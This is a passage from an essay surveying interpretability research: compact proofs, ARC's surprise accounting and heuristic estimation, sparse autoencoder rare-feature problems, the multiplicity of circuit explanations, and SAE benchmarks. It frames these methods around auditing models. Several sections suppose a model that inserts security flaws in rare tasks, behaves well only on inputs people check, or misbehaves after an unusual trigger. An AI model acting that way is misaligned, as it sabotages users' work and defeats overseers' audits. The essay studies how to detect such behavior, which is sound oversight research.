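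The earlier explanations were incomplete because they didn't specify how the neurons work together, but that doesn't mean the coset explanation is false. Wu and colleagues point out that turning an informal explanation into a proof takes judgment, and that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too harsh. All the networks they examined show the patterns that both earlier teams reported in single neurons, and any neuron input that shows both patterns must also have the structure that Wu and colleagues describe.

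The explanation that produced the best proof was therefore more detailed than either of its rivals, but it shortened the work remaining for someone who already had the explanation. An auditor who preferred the briefest account of these networks could easily have chosen one that provides no guarantees.

The proofs were also better at exposing flawed explanations than the usual test, which is to intervene on a network's internals. Stander and colleagues had used such interventions to support the coset explanation. Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network for which that explanation cannot hold, and the results still appeared to support it. By contrast, when their own proof failed, they often found a real gap in their explanation. Inspection showed that 45 of the 100 networks deviated from it, for example because some pairs of vectors had no neuron. The average bound for the other 55 was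 91.7%.

### Counting surprise

ARC supported the work on compact proofs but doesn't think that proofs will scale to large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proof is too strict, because a proof must rule out every unhelpful interaction between parts of a network, including interactions that nobody has any reason to expect. Proving that structure is absent is very hard. For example, proving that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros has long seemed infeasible, but treating the digits as random gives that answer immediately.

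ARC wants to allow this kind of reasoning. A heuristic explanation describes some structure in a network and assumes there is no more. The result is a best guess rather than a guarantee, and it can change if someone finds more structure. ARC produced a heuristic explanation of the model that finds the largest of several numbers, using roughly the same analysis as the 95.3% proof. Its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' lower bounds were, because it approximated the errors instead of assuming the worst case. But a heuristic explanation can make an auditor too confident, which a proof cannot.

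Without a guarantee, researchers need another way to tell good explanations from bad ones. ARC's proposal is to count bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The surprise of the explanation is the number of things in it that work out for no apparent reason, and it corresponds to proof length. The surprise given the explanation is how unlikely the behavior still looks once the explanation is taken into account, and it corresponds to tightness.

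ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight inputs, each either TRUE or FALSE. The top and bottom halves of the circuit process the same eight inputs, and a final gate combines the two results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. Explaining this takes four steps:

1. With no explanation, TRUE and FALSE seem equally likely for each input, so each output carries 1 bit of surprise. The total is 0 + 256 = 256 bits.
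2. The final gate is an OR gate, which gives TRUE for three of the four combinations it can receive. Noticing that it is OR rather than AND costs 1 bit, and each output now carries only log₂(1/0.75) bits. The total is 1 + 106.25 = 107.25 bits.
3. The NOT gates follow a pattern. Wherever an original input enters the circuit, exactly one of the two halves has a NOT gate, and at later positions either both halves have one or neither does. This makes the halves tend to disagree, though the tendency weakens at every layer as long as the AND and OR gates seem random. The final gate should therefore give TRUE with probability 0.78125. The pattern covers 15 pairs of positions and costs 15 more bits, so the total is 16 + 91.17 = 107.17 bits.
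4. Wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. This holds for 7 pairs of gates and costs 7 more bits. It follows that the bottom half is the exact negation of the top half, and "something or its negation" is always TRUE. The total is 23 + 0 = 23 bits.

ARC built the circuit by choosing the top half at random and then copying and negating it, so there is no further structure to find. More generally, ARC suggests comparing total surprise with the amount of optimization that produced the behavior. If they match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

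The third step shows why searching for explanations this way may be hard. It adds 15 bits and removes 15.08, so it lowers the total by only 0.08 bits, even though it contains most of the final explanation. If it had added one more bit, someone who accepted only steps that lower the total would have rejected it and never reached 23. ARC hopes to use gradient descent, which also works by small improvements, to find explanations of real networks.

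### Why "always TRUE" isn't an explanation

Surprise accounting resembles MDL and the two-part codes used for SAEs, but it can give a very different answer. Applying MDL to the circuit's 256 outputs would yield the description "always TRUE", which takes almost no bits and predicts every output, but doesn't explain why this circuit, with its 15 AND and OR gates, behaves that way. MDL used this way selects a simpler model of the data, whereas surprise accounting scores explanations of an existing model.

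"This model always behaves well" could be the shortest accurate summary of a million test conversations, but it gives an auditor no reason to expect good behavior in the next one. An explanation like the one in step 4 provides such a reason because it shows what would have to change for the output to be FALSE.

A more serious objection is that the number of bits depends on a reference class, the set of circuits that this one might have been. Counting 23 bits means assuming that each gate could equally well have been something else. If 50% of the circuits in the reference class consisted of a random half, its negation and a final OR gate, the same explanation would need about 1 bit. ARC's researchers accept that much of the accounting is still ambiguous or informal, and they want to allow explanations that combine several reference classes or use subjective ones. That flexibility is reasonable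 for research, but it means two auditors could score the same explanation differently without either making a mistake.

### From ten parameters to 432

ARC has since applied the method to trained networks. *AlgZoo* is ARC's collection of models that perform simple tasks and have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent the most time on models that take a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest. Explaining such a model, in ARC's sense, requires estimating its accuracy by reasoning from its weights, without assuming that a sample of inputs is representative.

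The smallest of the three models that ARC describes in detail has 10 parameters and takes two numbers as input. It is wrong on about one in 13,000 inputs. Its output has several linear pieces, which ARC checks one at a time in its explanation. Checking the signs of the parameters and the sizes of four of them takes 14 bits, and comparing coefficients in four of the pieces takes 4 more. In the last two pieces, the coefficients have to agree to within 1 part in 2,048, which adds about 22 bits. The total is around 40 bits, and almost no surprise remains. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the amount of optimization in training, so it counts the model as fully understood. The estimate took a handful of operations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

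A model with 32 parameters takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC believes it more or less understands this model, and its estimate of the model's accuracy is about as efficient as sampling.

ARC only partly explained the next model, which has 432 parameters, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. It found that 5 of the 16 neurons track easily described quantities, such as the largest number read before the most recent one. The researchers learned enough from this to build a larger model by hand that is right 99% of the time. But most of the other neurons have denser connections, and the researchers could not match most of the trained model's neurons to those of the handmade one. They had also made approximations without working out how much error these added.

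This would be a decent result by the usual standards of readability, since almost a third of the neurons have clear and probably accurate labels. It fails ARC's standard, though, because the labels don't add up to an estimate of how often the model is right. A reader can understand many of the parts and still be unable to predict the behavior of the whole. As recently as August, Hilton's *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (2026) described models of this size as remarkably challenging to interpret fully.

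### Explanations that nobody has to read

ARC's goals have shifted since it introduced surprise accounting. ARC's *Competing with sampling* proposes the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that every network has an explanation from which an algorithm can estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling with the same amount of computation. The explanation's length must be at most proportional to the size of the network. ARC says that the explanation may be as incomprehensible to people as the network itself.

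An explanation of this kind could be accurate and useful for oversight without being readable or short in absolute terms, although most researchers hope these properties will go together.

An early version of the conjecture allowed the explanation to simply state the average output. ARC closed this loophole by requiring the same explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network. The explanation must also support reasoning from the network's structure. Suppose a network outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs, and the only available argument suggests an average of 0. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. ARC's algorithm would count the hundred checked inputs as 1 but still assume an average of 0 for the rest. This seems perverse for ordinary networks, but it is sensible caution towards a model that might behave well only on the inputs people check.

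The clearest successes so far involve untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of deep network, with random weights. Its algorithm starts from the known distribution of the inputs and works out approximate averages, variances and higher-order correlations layer by layer, without running the network. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions outperformed sampling across a very wide range of amounts of computation, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth as much. But AIcrowd, which is running a contest with ARC to improve these methods, says they break down as networks get deeper.

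ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says that its algorithm would need to change for trained networks, because correlations that it ignores can become important during training. The algorithm would need a way to identify which correlations to track, and ARC's leading idea is to use compression. If a network has structure that would cause errors in an algorithm that assumes none, it should be possible to use that structure to describe the network more briefly. A short enough description would contain all the structure that the algorithm needs.

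This is the most direct argument in ARC's work for a link between compression and trust, but it is still mostly a hope. ARC doesn't think the idea works quite as stated, and an ARC researcher wrote in 2026 that the group does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director puts the chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%. Anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a type of math problem by running it, but nobody can yet predict the rate by analyzing how the model works. The director thinks an explanation that would allow such a prediction very likely exists, but that finding explanations is more likely than not to be much harder than training the networks.

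## What a shorter explanation can leave out

ARC mostly estimates how often a model is right, and description length is usually measured in bits per activation, so both are averages over many inputs. An auditor often cares most about behavior that barely affects any average. If a coding model inserts a security flaw in one task out of a million, a rule that prefers short explanations may drop the part the auditor needs.

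### What a rare feature costs

The formula for code length gives a rough idea of how rare a feature must be for a shorter explanation to leave it out. The illustrative calculation below is not from Ayonrinde and colleagues, but it uses their figures for GPT-2: 65 active features per token, a dictionary of 25,000 features, 7 bits for each feature's strength, and activations of 768 numbers.

Suppose that whenever the model is about to insert the flaw, an SAE represents its activation with five common features, labeled things like "Python code" and "passwords". A researcher could add one new feature that replaces all five. Both SAEs would rebuild the activation equally well, but the five common features also fire on a lot of harmless text, so their labels give an auditor no reason to look closer. The new feature would fire only on the sabotage. Whether adding it shortens the description of the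 activation depends on how the sender identifies features.

The simplest code gives every feature an index of the same length. Then:

saving per firing = 4 × (7 + log₂ 25,000) ≈ 86 bits

cost per token = 65 × log₂ (25,001 / 25,000) ≈ 0.00375 bits

Adding a feature to the dictionary makes every index slightly longer, so every token takes slightly more bits to send, whether or not the new feature fires. The feature therefore shortens the code only if it fires more than about once in 23,000 tokens. If it fires once in ten million tokens, it adds about 37,500 bits for every 86 it saves.

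A better code gives rare features long indices and leaves the others almost unchanged. A feature that fires once in ten million tokens needs an index of about 23.3 bits plus 7 bits for its strength, or 30.3 bits per firing. Using the five common features instead takes 108 bits, so each firing saves about 78. The sender also has to transmit the new dictionary entry once, which takes 768 × 7 = 5,376 bits. The savings make up for this after about 70 firings, or 700 million tokens.

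That is a realistic amount of data, since Google trained its public Gemma Scope SAEs on 4 to 8 billion tokens (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*). So the objection to description length is weaker than it first appears, because under a sensible code a rare feature can save more bits than it takes to describe. In practice, though, the gain would be too small to notice. Over 8 billion tokens the feature would save about 57,000 bits out of 11 trillion, or one part in 200 million, and two separately trained SAEs will differ by far more than that for other reasons.

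The limit on error wouldn't protect the feature either. If an SAE completely failed to rebuild one activation in ten million, its FVE would fall by only about 0.0000001. It could leave out the sabotage altogether and still be well within any tolerance a researcher is likely to set.

If the behavior never occurs in the data, a feature for it adds 5,376 bits and saves none, so including it makes the total description longer under either code. This may be the most important case for audits, because a model that misbehaves only after some unusual signal might never do so in the available text.

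The reconstruction and sparsity terms in an SAE's training loss are averages too, and real SAEs miss rare concepts. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, note that Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, while a 34-million-feature SAE had features for only about 60% of them. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), an SAE trained on bird photographs learned no dedicated feature for purple underparts, which appeared in very few of the photographs. SAEs have also missed a concept that researchers planted in a model.

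### Giving rare cases more weight

An obvious reply is to change the average. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, were responding to an earlier observation that an SAE might need a billion features to reliably capture a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. They proposed specialized SAEs, which concentrate on one subject:

1. Collect a small set of seed texts about the subject. For physics, the researchers used 9,200 tokens.
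2. Search a large general collection for similar text. This produced 13.9 million tokens.
3. Continue training an existing general SAE on what the search found.

The researchers compared the physics SAE with one trained further on general text. At the same L0, replacing the model's activations with the physics SAE's reconstructions did less damage to the model's predictions on physics text. The physics SAE's features also covered more of the rare physics terms.

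Even within physics some concepts are much rarer than others, so the researchers also tried a tilted loss:

tilted loss = (1/*t*) × ln(average of exp(*t* × loss on each example))

When *t* is close to 0, the tilted loss is close to the ordinary average. As *t* grows, it approaches the largest loss in the batch. If four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the average is 2. With *t* = 1, the tilted loss is about 3.7, and the badly rebuilt example has about 95% of the influence on the next training step. In a test on a very small language model, the tilted loss lowered the maximum error and the error on rare tokens but slightly raised the average error.

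Muhamed and colleagues describe a tradeoff between coverage and control, in which the tilted loss produced broader features that covered more rare concepts, while ordinary training produced narrower features that are better for precise edits. The tilted loss also raised the features' automated readability scores. Specializing without the tilted loss improved the tradeoff between L0 and prediction but did not improve readability over the baseline.

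The researchers' practical test used a classifier that had learned to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. They switched off the features that contributed most to its reliance on gender, then measured its accuracy on male and female members of both professions. The lowest accuracy among the four groups was 76.0% with a general SAE and 88.5% with a specialized one. Retraining the classifier nearly closed that gap, bringing the figures to 89.0% and 89.5%. The researchers also knew that gender was the problem and used labeled data to choose which features to remove. An auditor looking for an unknown rare behavior would have neither advantage.

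O'Neill and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) only on medical questions and answers, about 50 million tokens, and report that these explained 15–20% more variance than comparable Gemma Scope SAEs. They argue that an SAE trained on broad data uses its limited dictionary for common, generic patterns. If so, an auditor might need a separate SAE for each subject of concern.

Vafaii and colleagues changed the learning rule instead. In ordinary gradient descent, the average update to a feature's direction is proportional to how often the feature fires, so a feature that fires once in ten million tokens takes about 100,000 times as long to learn as one that fires once in a hundred. Adam, the optimizer used to train many SAEs, corrects for only part of this. If the frequencies of 16,384 features are inversely proportional to their rank, the rarest feature learns at least 16,384 times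 more slowly than the most common one under plain gradient descent, and at least 128 times more slowly in a simplified analysis of Adam.

One learning rule divides out how often each feature fires, so that rare and common features learn at the same rate. On synthetic data with 16,384 known features, the method using this rule detected the rarest quarter of features better than every SAE in the comparison. The method also infers feature strengths differently, by repeated refinement, so the learning rule may not account for all of the improvement. The proof that the rates become equal holds the inferred strengths fixed and assumes that the method's expected firing frequencies match the real ones. The method also takes more computation, and it can't learn a feature that never fires.

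These methods fix different problems. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) distinguishes gaps in the training data from errors in inferring which features are active, and recommends testing fixes for each separately. Better inference may only produce a more accurate description that still uses the wrong features.

ARC has suggested some untested ways to aim an explanation directly at a rare event. A researcher could start from a claim that sampling supports, such as "the model inserts a flaw in fewer than one task in a million", look for the explanation with the lowest total surprise, and then use that explanation to estimate how likely a flaw is. In ARC's circuit example, someone who knew only that the output is TRUE on at least 99% of inputs would probably still find the 23-bit explanation, which implies that the output is always TRUE. Alternatively,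 a researcher could first explain the model's average performance and then tune the explanation towards the rare event, so that explaining the event no longer competes with explaining everything else the model does.

Most of these replies require someone to name the rare event, or at least its subject, in advance. The tilted loss on its own doesn't, because it gives weight to whatever text the SAE reconstructs worst. But that text could easily be a garbled table or a passage in an obscure language, and there is little reason to expect it to be the dangerous case.

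### Many explanations fit the same network

Even if an auditor has the right data and an explanation that fits all of it, thousands of other explanations may fit equally well.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every circuit, meaning every subset of its neurons and connections that links inputs to output. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly when run alone. The circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, which assign a logical operation such as AND or OR to each neuron, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations of the same network.

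They also worked in the other direction, choosing an algorithm first and then looking for it in the network. They tried two algorithms for XOR and found perfect matches for both, 159 in total. A match was perfect if changing a value inside the network always had the effect the algorithm predicted. Since both algorithms matched perfectly, this kind of causal test doesn't guarantee a unique answer either.

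Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the researchers skipped the densest circuits. In a network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. But training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four tasks. Language models perform many tasks, so the problem may be less severe for them than the growth with network size suggests, but nobody has shown this.

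*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can learn substantially different features even when they differ only in their random starting values. An auditor who trains one SAE and finds no feature for deception might have found one with different starting values.

A preference for short explanations would reduce the number of candidates, but Méloux and colleagues doubt that it would leave only one. They report that neither simplicity nor sparsity did so in their experiments. They also ask whether it is reasonable to reject a completely different account of a network because it involves one more neuron. It probably isn't, because one extra neuron adds only a few bits and another measure of simplicity might reverse the ranking.

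A stricter test of accuracy seems more promising. Méloux and colleagues ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed. The six-part explanation of "The princess lost" passed a test like that but failed badly when Bushnaq and colleagues switched the other parts back on in the worst combination. Méloux and colleagues similarly suggest requiring a causal justification for everything an explanation leaves out. This would presumably eliminate many of the 45,000 explanations, though they didn't measure how many.

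Two explanations of a model could make the same predictions for every test case but different predictions about what the model will do after release, and an auditor couldn't tell from the test cases which one to believe. Some researchers would say that having many explanations is harmless as long as each one predicts what the model does, which is reasonable if the predictions also hold for untested inputs.

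### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) simplified small transformers, ran the simplified versions as models in their own right, and compared them with the originals on familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

The first task was to close brackets correctly in sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep in the training data. The trained model computed each position's nesting depth, then used its second attention step to find the most recent bracket still open. The researchers simplified this step by keeping only the few directions along which its internal vectors varied most. With four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right,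 but the simplified model often made different predictions.

Another simplification had the opposite problem. The researchers restricted the attention step to the single bracket with the highest attention score. The simplified model matched the original well on familiar and new patterns, but it was slightly more accurate than the original when brackets were nested more deeply than in training. An auditor who studied this version would overestimate the original model's reliability, whereas the first simplification would lead them to underestimate what the model can do in new situations, and they might miss a dangerous ability.

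The researchers found similar gaps in models trained on Java code and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gaps were largest when the model had to do something precise, such as repeat a name from earlier in the program. Simplifying one attention component cut agreement on repeated names to 75% on Java and to as low as 61% on the other languages. More deeply nested Java showed no clear gap, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

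Friedman and colleagues offer two possible causes. The first is that they chose the directions using familiar data, so including unfamiliar data might help. The second, more worrying, is that some features may account for little of the variation between activations but still matter a lot in new situations, which more data would not necessarily fix. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives a simple example of a network that computes one easy feature and one hard one. Keeping only the two strongest directions in its activations preserved the easy feature perfectly but left accuracy on the hard one at chance. Accuracy on the hard feature improved only with four or more directions.

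FVE has the same bias, since an explanation scores higher when it captures whatever varies most. The researchers used small models and simplified one component at a time, so the gaps may be a different size in larger models. But the experiments show that a short explanation with a near-perfect score on familiar data can be wrong about new data.

### Why there has to be some limit on complexity

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows why accepting whatever explanation fits best, regardless of its length, fails.

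They study causal abstraction, a way of testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. Take a sentence like "Anna and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to", which a model should complete with "Anna". One algorithm first records whether the person giving is the first or the second to be named, then answers with the other one. To test whether a model works this way, a researcher does the following:

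1. Train an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites an activation as a new list of numbers, some of which are supposed to store the algorithm's record.
2. Run the model on a second sentence in which the other person does the giving.
3. Copy the supposed record from the second run into the first, and convert the result back into an ordinary activation.
4. Check whether the model's answer changes as the algorithm predicts.

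Researchers usually require the map between the network and the algorithm to be linear, often a rotation in practice, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity. Sutter and colleagues prove that without this limit, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs the task, under fairly weak assumptions. The main assumptions are that no layer loses information about the input, that every layer can still lead to every possible output, and that the network has enough neurons in the right order to hold the algorithm's steps.

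In their experiments, the maps could find the algorithm even in networks that could not do the task. When the map was itself a neural network with eight layers, the test gave nearly perfect results for a language model with 410 million parameters at every stage of training, including before it began. An untrained model has learned nothing about Anna and Ben, so the map must have supplied the algorithm. With a linear map, the results were nearly perfect only once the model was fully trained.

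When the researchers tested a map on names that were not in the map's own training data, accuracy was low. The theorem shows only that a perfect map exists, not that a researcher could learn one that works on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues see this as a reason to make generalization a bigger part of such tests.

The researchers don't know how to set the limit on complexity, and they note that an earlier debate about probes left the same question unresolved. One proposal in that debate was to use minimum description length (MDL), which penalizes a probe for its complexity. Linear maps seem about right in these experiments because their success roughly matches the model's ability, but the researchers say they can't justify this intuition formally. Other work has found features that networks don't store linearly, and a strict rule in favor of linear maps would miss those.

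### What simplicity is still good for

If a very simple map is enough to match the model to an algorithm, that is decent evidence that the model has learned something like the algorithm, although a match alone means very little. As training went on, simpler and simpler maps were enough. To use simplicity this way, an auditor has to count the length of everything the explanation relies on, including the map. Otherwise a researcher can make an explanation look short by moving the complicated part somewhere else.

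Simplicity is much weaker evidence that an explanation is complete. Whether a rare feature saves more bits than it adds depends mostly on the data. Suppose the auditor writes a thousand examples of the sabotage and adds them to ten million tokens of ordinary text. Even with indices of equal length, the new feature now saves about 86,000 bits and adds about 43,000, so the same rule that rejected it before would keep it. The choice of data matters more here than the choice between L0 and description length.

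An auditor should therefore consider length last. The auditor should first decide which cases matter and set a separate error limit for them, so that good results on ordinary text can't hide a failure, and then test the explanation on kinds of input that weren't used to produce it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call success on such data fruitfulness and list it with simplicity among the most important virtues for choosing between explanations. If several explanations pass, the shortest is a sensible choice, since it has less room to store the test cases and takes less time to read, but the auditor should use a long explanation if it is the only one that passes.

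## Benchmark comparisons of sparse autoencoders and probes

Benchmarks that score the same SAE on several criteria are the most direct way to find out whether the criteria agree. For *SAEBench*, researchers trained more than 200 SAEs of eight designs on activations from two small open language models. The dictionaries ranged from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, and L0 from 20 to 1,000. The researchers used eight tests:

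| Test | What counts as success | L0 that tends to do best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss recovered | The model predicts text almost as well from rebuilt activations as from its own | High |
| Readability | A language model can predict from a label which texts activate a feature | Low |
| Sparse probing | One feature alone detects a chosen concept, such as sentiment | Moderate |
| Absorption | The feature for a general concept fires on every instance of it | High |
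| Editing facts | Changing features moves Paris to Japan but leaves its language French | High |
| Removing a bias | Switching off a few features stops a classifier from relying on gender | Moderate |
| Separating classes | Switching off one class's features doesn't affect classifiers for other classes | High |
| Unlearning | Suppressing features removes knowledge of biology but little else | No clear pattern reported |

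No L0 was best on every test. A lower L0, meaning fewer active features, often made each feature easier to interpret, but a higher L0 did better on most tests of what someone could do with the features. The researchers suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise. They decline to combine the test results into one score because the weights would be arbitrary.

### Better reconstruction, worse concepts

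Most new SAE designs aim for better reconstruction at a given L0, but this was a poor predictor of results on the other tests. The clearest case is the Matryoshka SAE, which trains several nested dictionaries at once, so that the first part has to roughly reconstruct the activation by itself and later parts add detail. At the same L0, Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations less accurately than two simpler designs, but at typical L0s they did best on five of the eight tests, including absorption, sparse probing and removing a bias.

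The earlier example of birds and animals is a case of absorption. A person or language model given examples of the feature for "animal other than a bird" may well label it "animal". *SAEBench* describes how a feature for words starting with S could fire on 95% of them and miss an arbitrary 5%, on which another feature fires instead. If this happened to a feature labeled "deception", an auditor who watched only that feature wouldn't know which kinds of deception it missed.

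As dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 features, reconstruction and readability generally improved for every design, but absorption got worse, and for most designs so did the removal of biases. Matryoshka SAEs were the exception, with only slightly more absorption and generally better removal of biases. The researchers suspect that feature splitting caused the declines. When a feature splits, each narrower feature gets a more precise label, but someone who wants everything the model represents about gender has to find more features.

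The Matryoshka SAEs' advantage in removing biases did not appear in the smaller of the two models. Several tests need concepts that researchers have already labeled, so these tests examine only a small fraction of each dictionary.

### Readable features don't always steer well

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* compares readability with steering, which means adding a feature's direction to a model's activations to change what it writes. The researchers trained 90 SAEs on three open models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. A language model scored the readability of each SAE's features. The researchers then steered the models with 100 features from each SAE, and a language model rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so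 text that strongly expresses the concept but makes no sense scores poorly.

They measured agreement with Kendall's rank coefficient, which compares every pair of SAEs:

τ = (pairs ranked the same way by both scores − pairs ranked in opposite ways) / all pairs

The coefficient was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.42. If ties are ignored, this means the more readable SAE also steered better in about 65% of the 4,005 pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The true correlation could be somewhat stronger, because noise in either score lowers the coefficient, and Chanin found that small differences in readability scores are often noise.

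The link was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, with a coefficient of 0.54 at an L0 of about 50. It fell to 0.18 at 160 and was slightly negative at 520 and 820. With only 15 SAEs at each level, only the result at 50 is clearly distinguishable from chance.

The researchers then looked for the features that steer best. They amplified one feature at a time and measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next words:

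*C* = −average of log *p* over the *k* most likely next tokens

They ranked features by how much *C* changed in either direction and kept the best group for each SAE. This raised average steering scores from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40. The correlation between an SAE's readability and its improvement was −0.07, indistinguishable from zero. The researchers conclude that readability is at best irrelevant for the most effective features.

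I think this conclusion is too strong.

The researchers compared readability with each SAE's percentage gain from selection rather than with how well it steered afterwards. If a readable SAE's steering score rises from 0.20 to 0.40 and a less readable one's rises from 0.10 to 0.20, both gain 100%. Readability then doesn't predict the gain, even though the readable SAE still steers twice as well.

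Even so, there is good reason to expect a gap between how readable a feature is and how well it steers, because a label usually describes the texts that make a feature fire, whereas steering depends on what the feature does to the model's output. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that pushes the model towards the word "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the Gospel of John. The automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention "John". Preliminary work in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) similarly links a feature's ability to steer the model to its connections with later parts of the network. An auditor who wants to know what a feature causes therefore also needs a description of its effects.

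### When an SAE is too sparse

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, and that an SAE with a lower L0 learns the wrong features. Researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice that trades accuracy for simplicity.

One experiment used artificial activations built from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE trained with an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly, while one trained with an L0 of 5 learned only mixtures of them. The second SAE still had a lower mean squared error (2.73) than an SAE built by hand from the correct features and also limited to an L0 of 5 (4.88).

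The incorrect SAE did better because some of the true features often occur together. If "Canada" and "cold" often appear in the same text and the SAE can use only one feature, a direction pointing partly towards both will give a smaller average error than a direction for either one alone. Features that rarely occur together also get mixed, but with a negative sign, so a feature for French poetry might include a small negative component of the Harry Potter feature. In a smaller experiment, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an SAE at the correct answer with an L0 slightly too low, and training moved it away, so the mixing isn't only a result of training getting stuck.

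Anyone choosing between the two SAEs by FVE at a fixed L0 would reject the correct one. Choosing by description length could also lead a researcher to pick the incorrect SAE. If the researcher tolerated an error of 2.73, the incorrect SAE's code would be less than half as long as that of a correct SAE with 11 active features. A stricter tolerance would prevent this, but nobody knows how strict it has to be for a real language model.

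Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a way to estimate the right L0 without knowing the true features. In a good SAE, most features are unrelated to any given activation, so their directions should barely overlap with it. They train SAEs at many L0s and look for the value at which this overlap is smallest. The method found the correct value of 11 in the artificial data. In two small language models, the overlap rose sharply below an L0 of about 200. The SAEs also did best at roughly that L0 on a benchmark of over 100 detection tasks. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

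This is hard to reconcile with the *SAEBench* finding that a lower L0 often makes features more readable. One possible explanation is that readability scores test when a feature fires, not where its direction points. A feature that mixes "Canada" with a little "cold" might still fire only on texts about Canada and get an excellent score. Real models also may not have a single correct L0. At an L0 of 750, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that some features fired too often while others fired too rarely.

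### Good scores with nothing to find

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues give a stronger reason to doubt readability scores. They trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. These SAEs often had readability and reconstruction scores similar to those of SAEs for trained models, across a wide range of model sizes and several ways of randomizing the weights.

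The activations of a random network still depend on the text, so a feature might fire whenever the word "bank" appears. That feature is easy to label accurately, but the label describes only the input, not anything the network has learned. Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely compare their results with those from a random network and measure how abstract the features are. A feature for "texts in which someone is being misled" would be much better evidence of learning than a feature for one word.

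Tests that intervene on the model can fail in a similar way. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) fixed parts of an SAE at random values and trained only the rest. On single-feature sparse probing, these SAEs were about as accurate as fully trained ones. On the fact-editing test, SAEs with random dictionary directions scored 0.57 to 0.62, which was competitive with full training. If SAEs with random directions can pass a test, passing it is weak evidence that an SAE has found the concepts a model uses.

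An average readability score can also hide unreadable features. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described an extreme hypothetical case in which 24,000 of an SAE's 25,000 features each fire on one particular pair of words, while the other 1,000 fire almost constantly and contain everything else about the activation. The average score would be excellent, but an auditor looking at any given token would mostly see the 1,000 unreadable features. The researchers recommend weighting each feature's score by how often it fires.

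### Preserving what matters

FVE also doesn't measure whether an error affects the model's behavior, and by 2024 there were signs that SAE errors were not harmless noise. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite work from that year suggesting that the errors may be "pathological". Researchers who traced the causes of a model's behavior also found that a significant part of the effect passed through what the SAE had failed to reconstruct.

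One response was to train SAEs to preserve the model's outputs. Apollo Research's 2024 paper *Identifying functionally important features with end-to-end sparse dictionary learning* inserted the SAE's output into the running model and minimized the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the original ones. Ordinary SAEs needed more than twice as many active features per token to preserve the same performance. An explanation can therefore be much shorter if it only has to preserve the model's outputs.

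But with the shorter explanation, the rebuilt activations differed greatly from the originals in later layers, which suggests that the model was computing similar predictions in a different way. SAEs trained this way also learned different features from different random starting values. Adding a penalty for errors in later layers largely fixed both problems without requiring more active features, and the resulting features were at least as readable as those of ordinary SAEs. This is one of the better cases of the criteria agreeing, although training took longer and the models were small.

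Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, asks which probes would still work after an SAE has compressed the activations. Suppose *y* is a list of labels to predict, such as whether each text is harmful. Deshpande fits one regularized linear probe to the original activations and another to the rebuilt ones, then compares their predictions:

readout distortion = ‖predictions of *y* from original activations − predictions of *y* from rebuilt activations‖²

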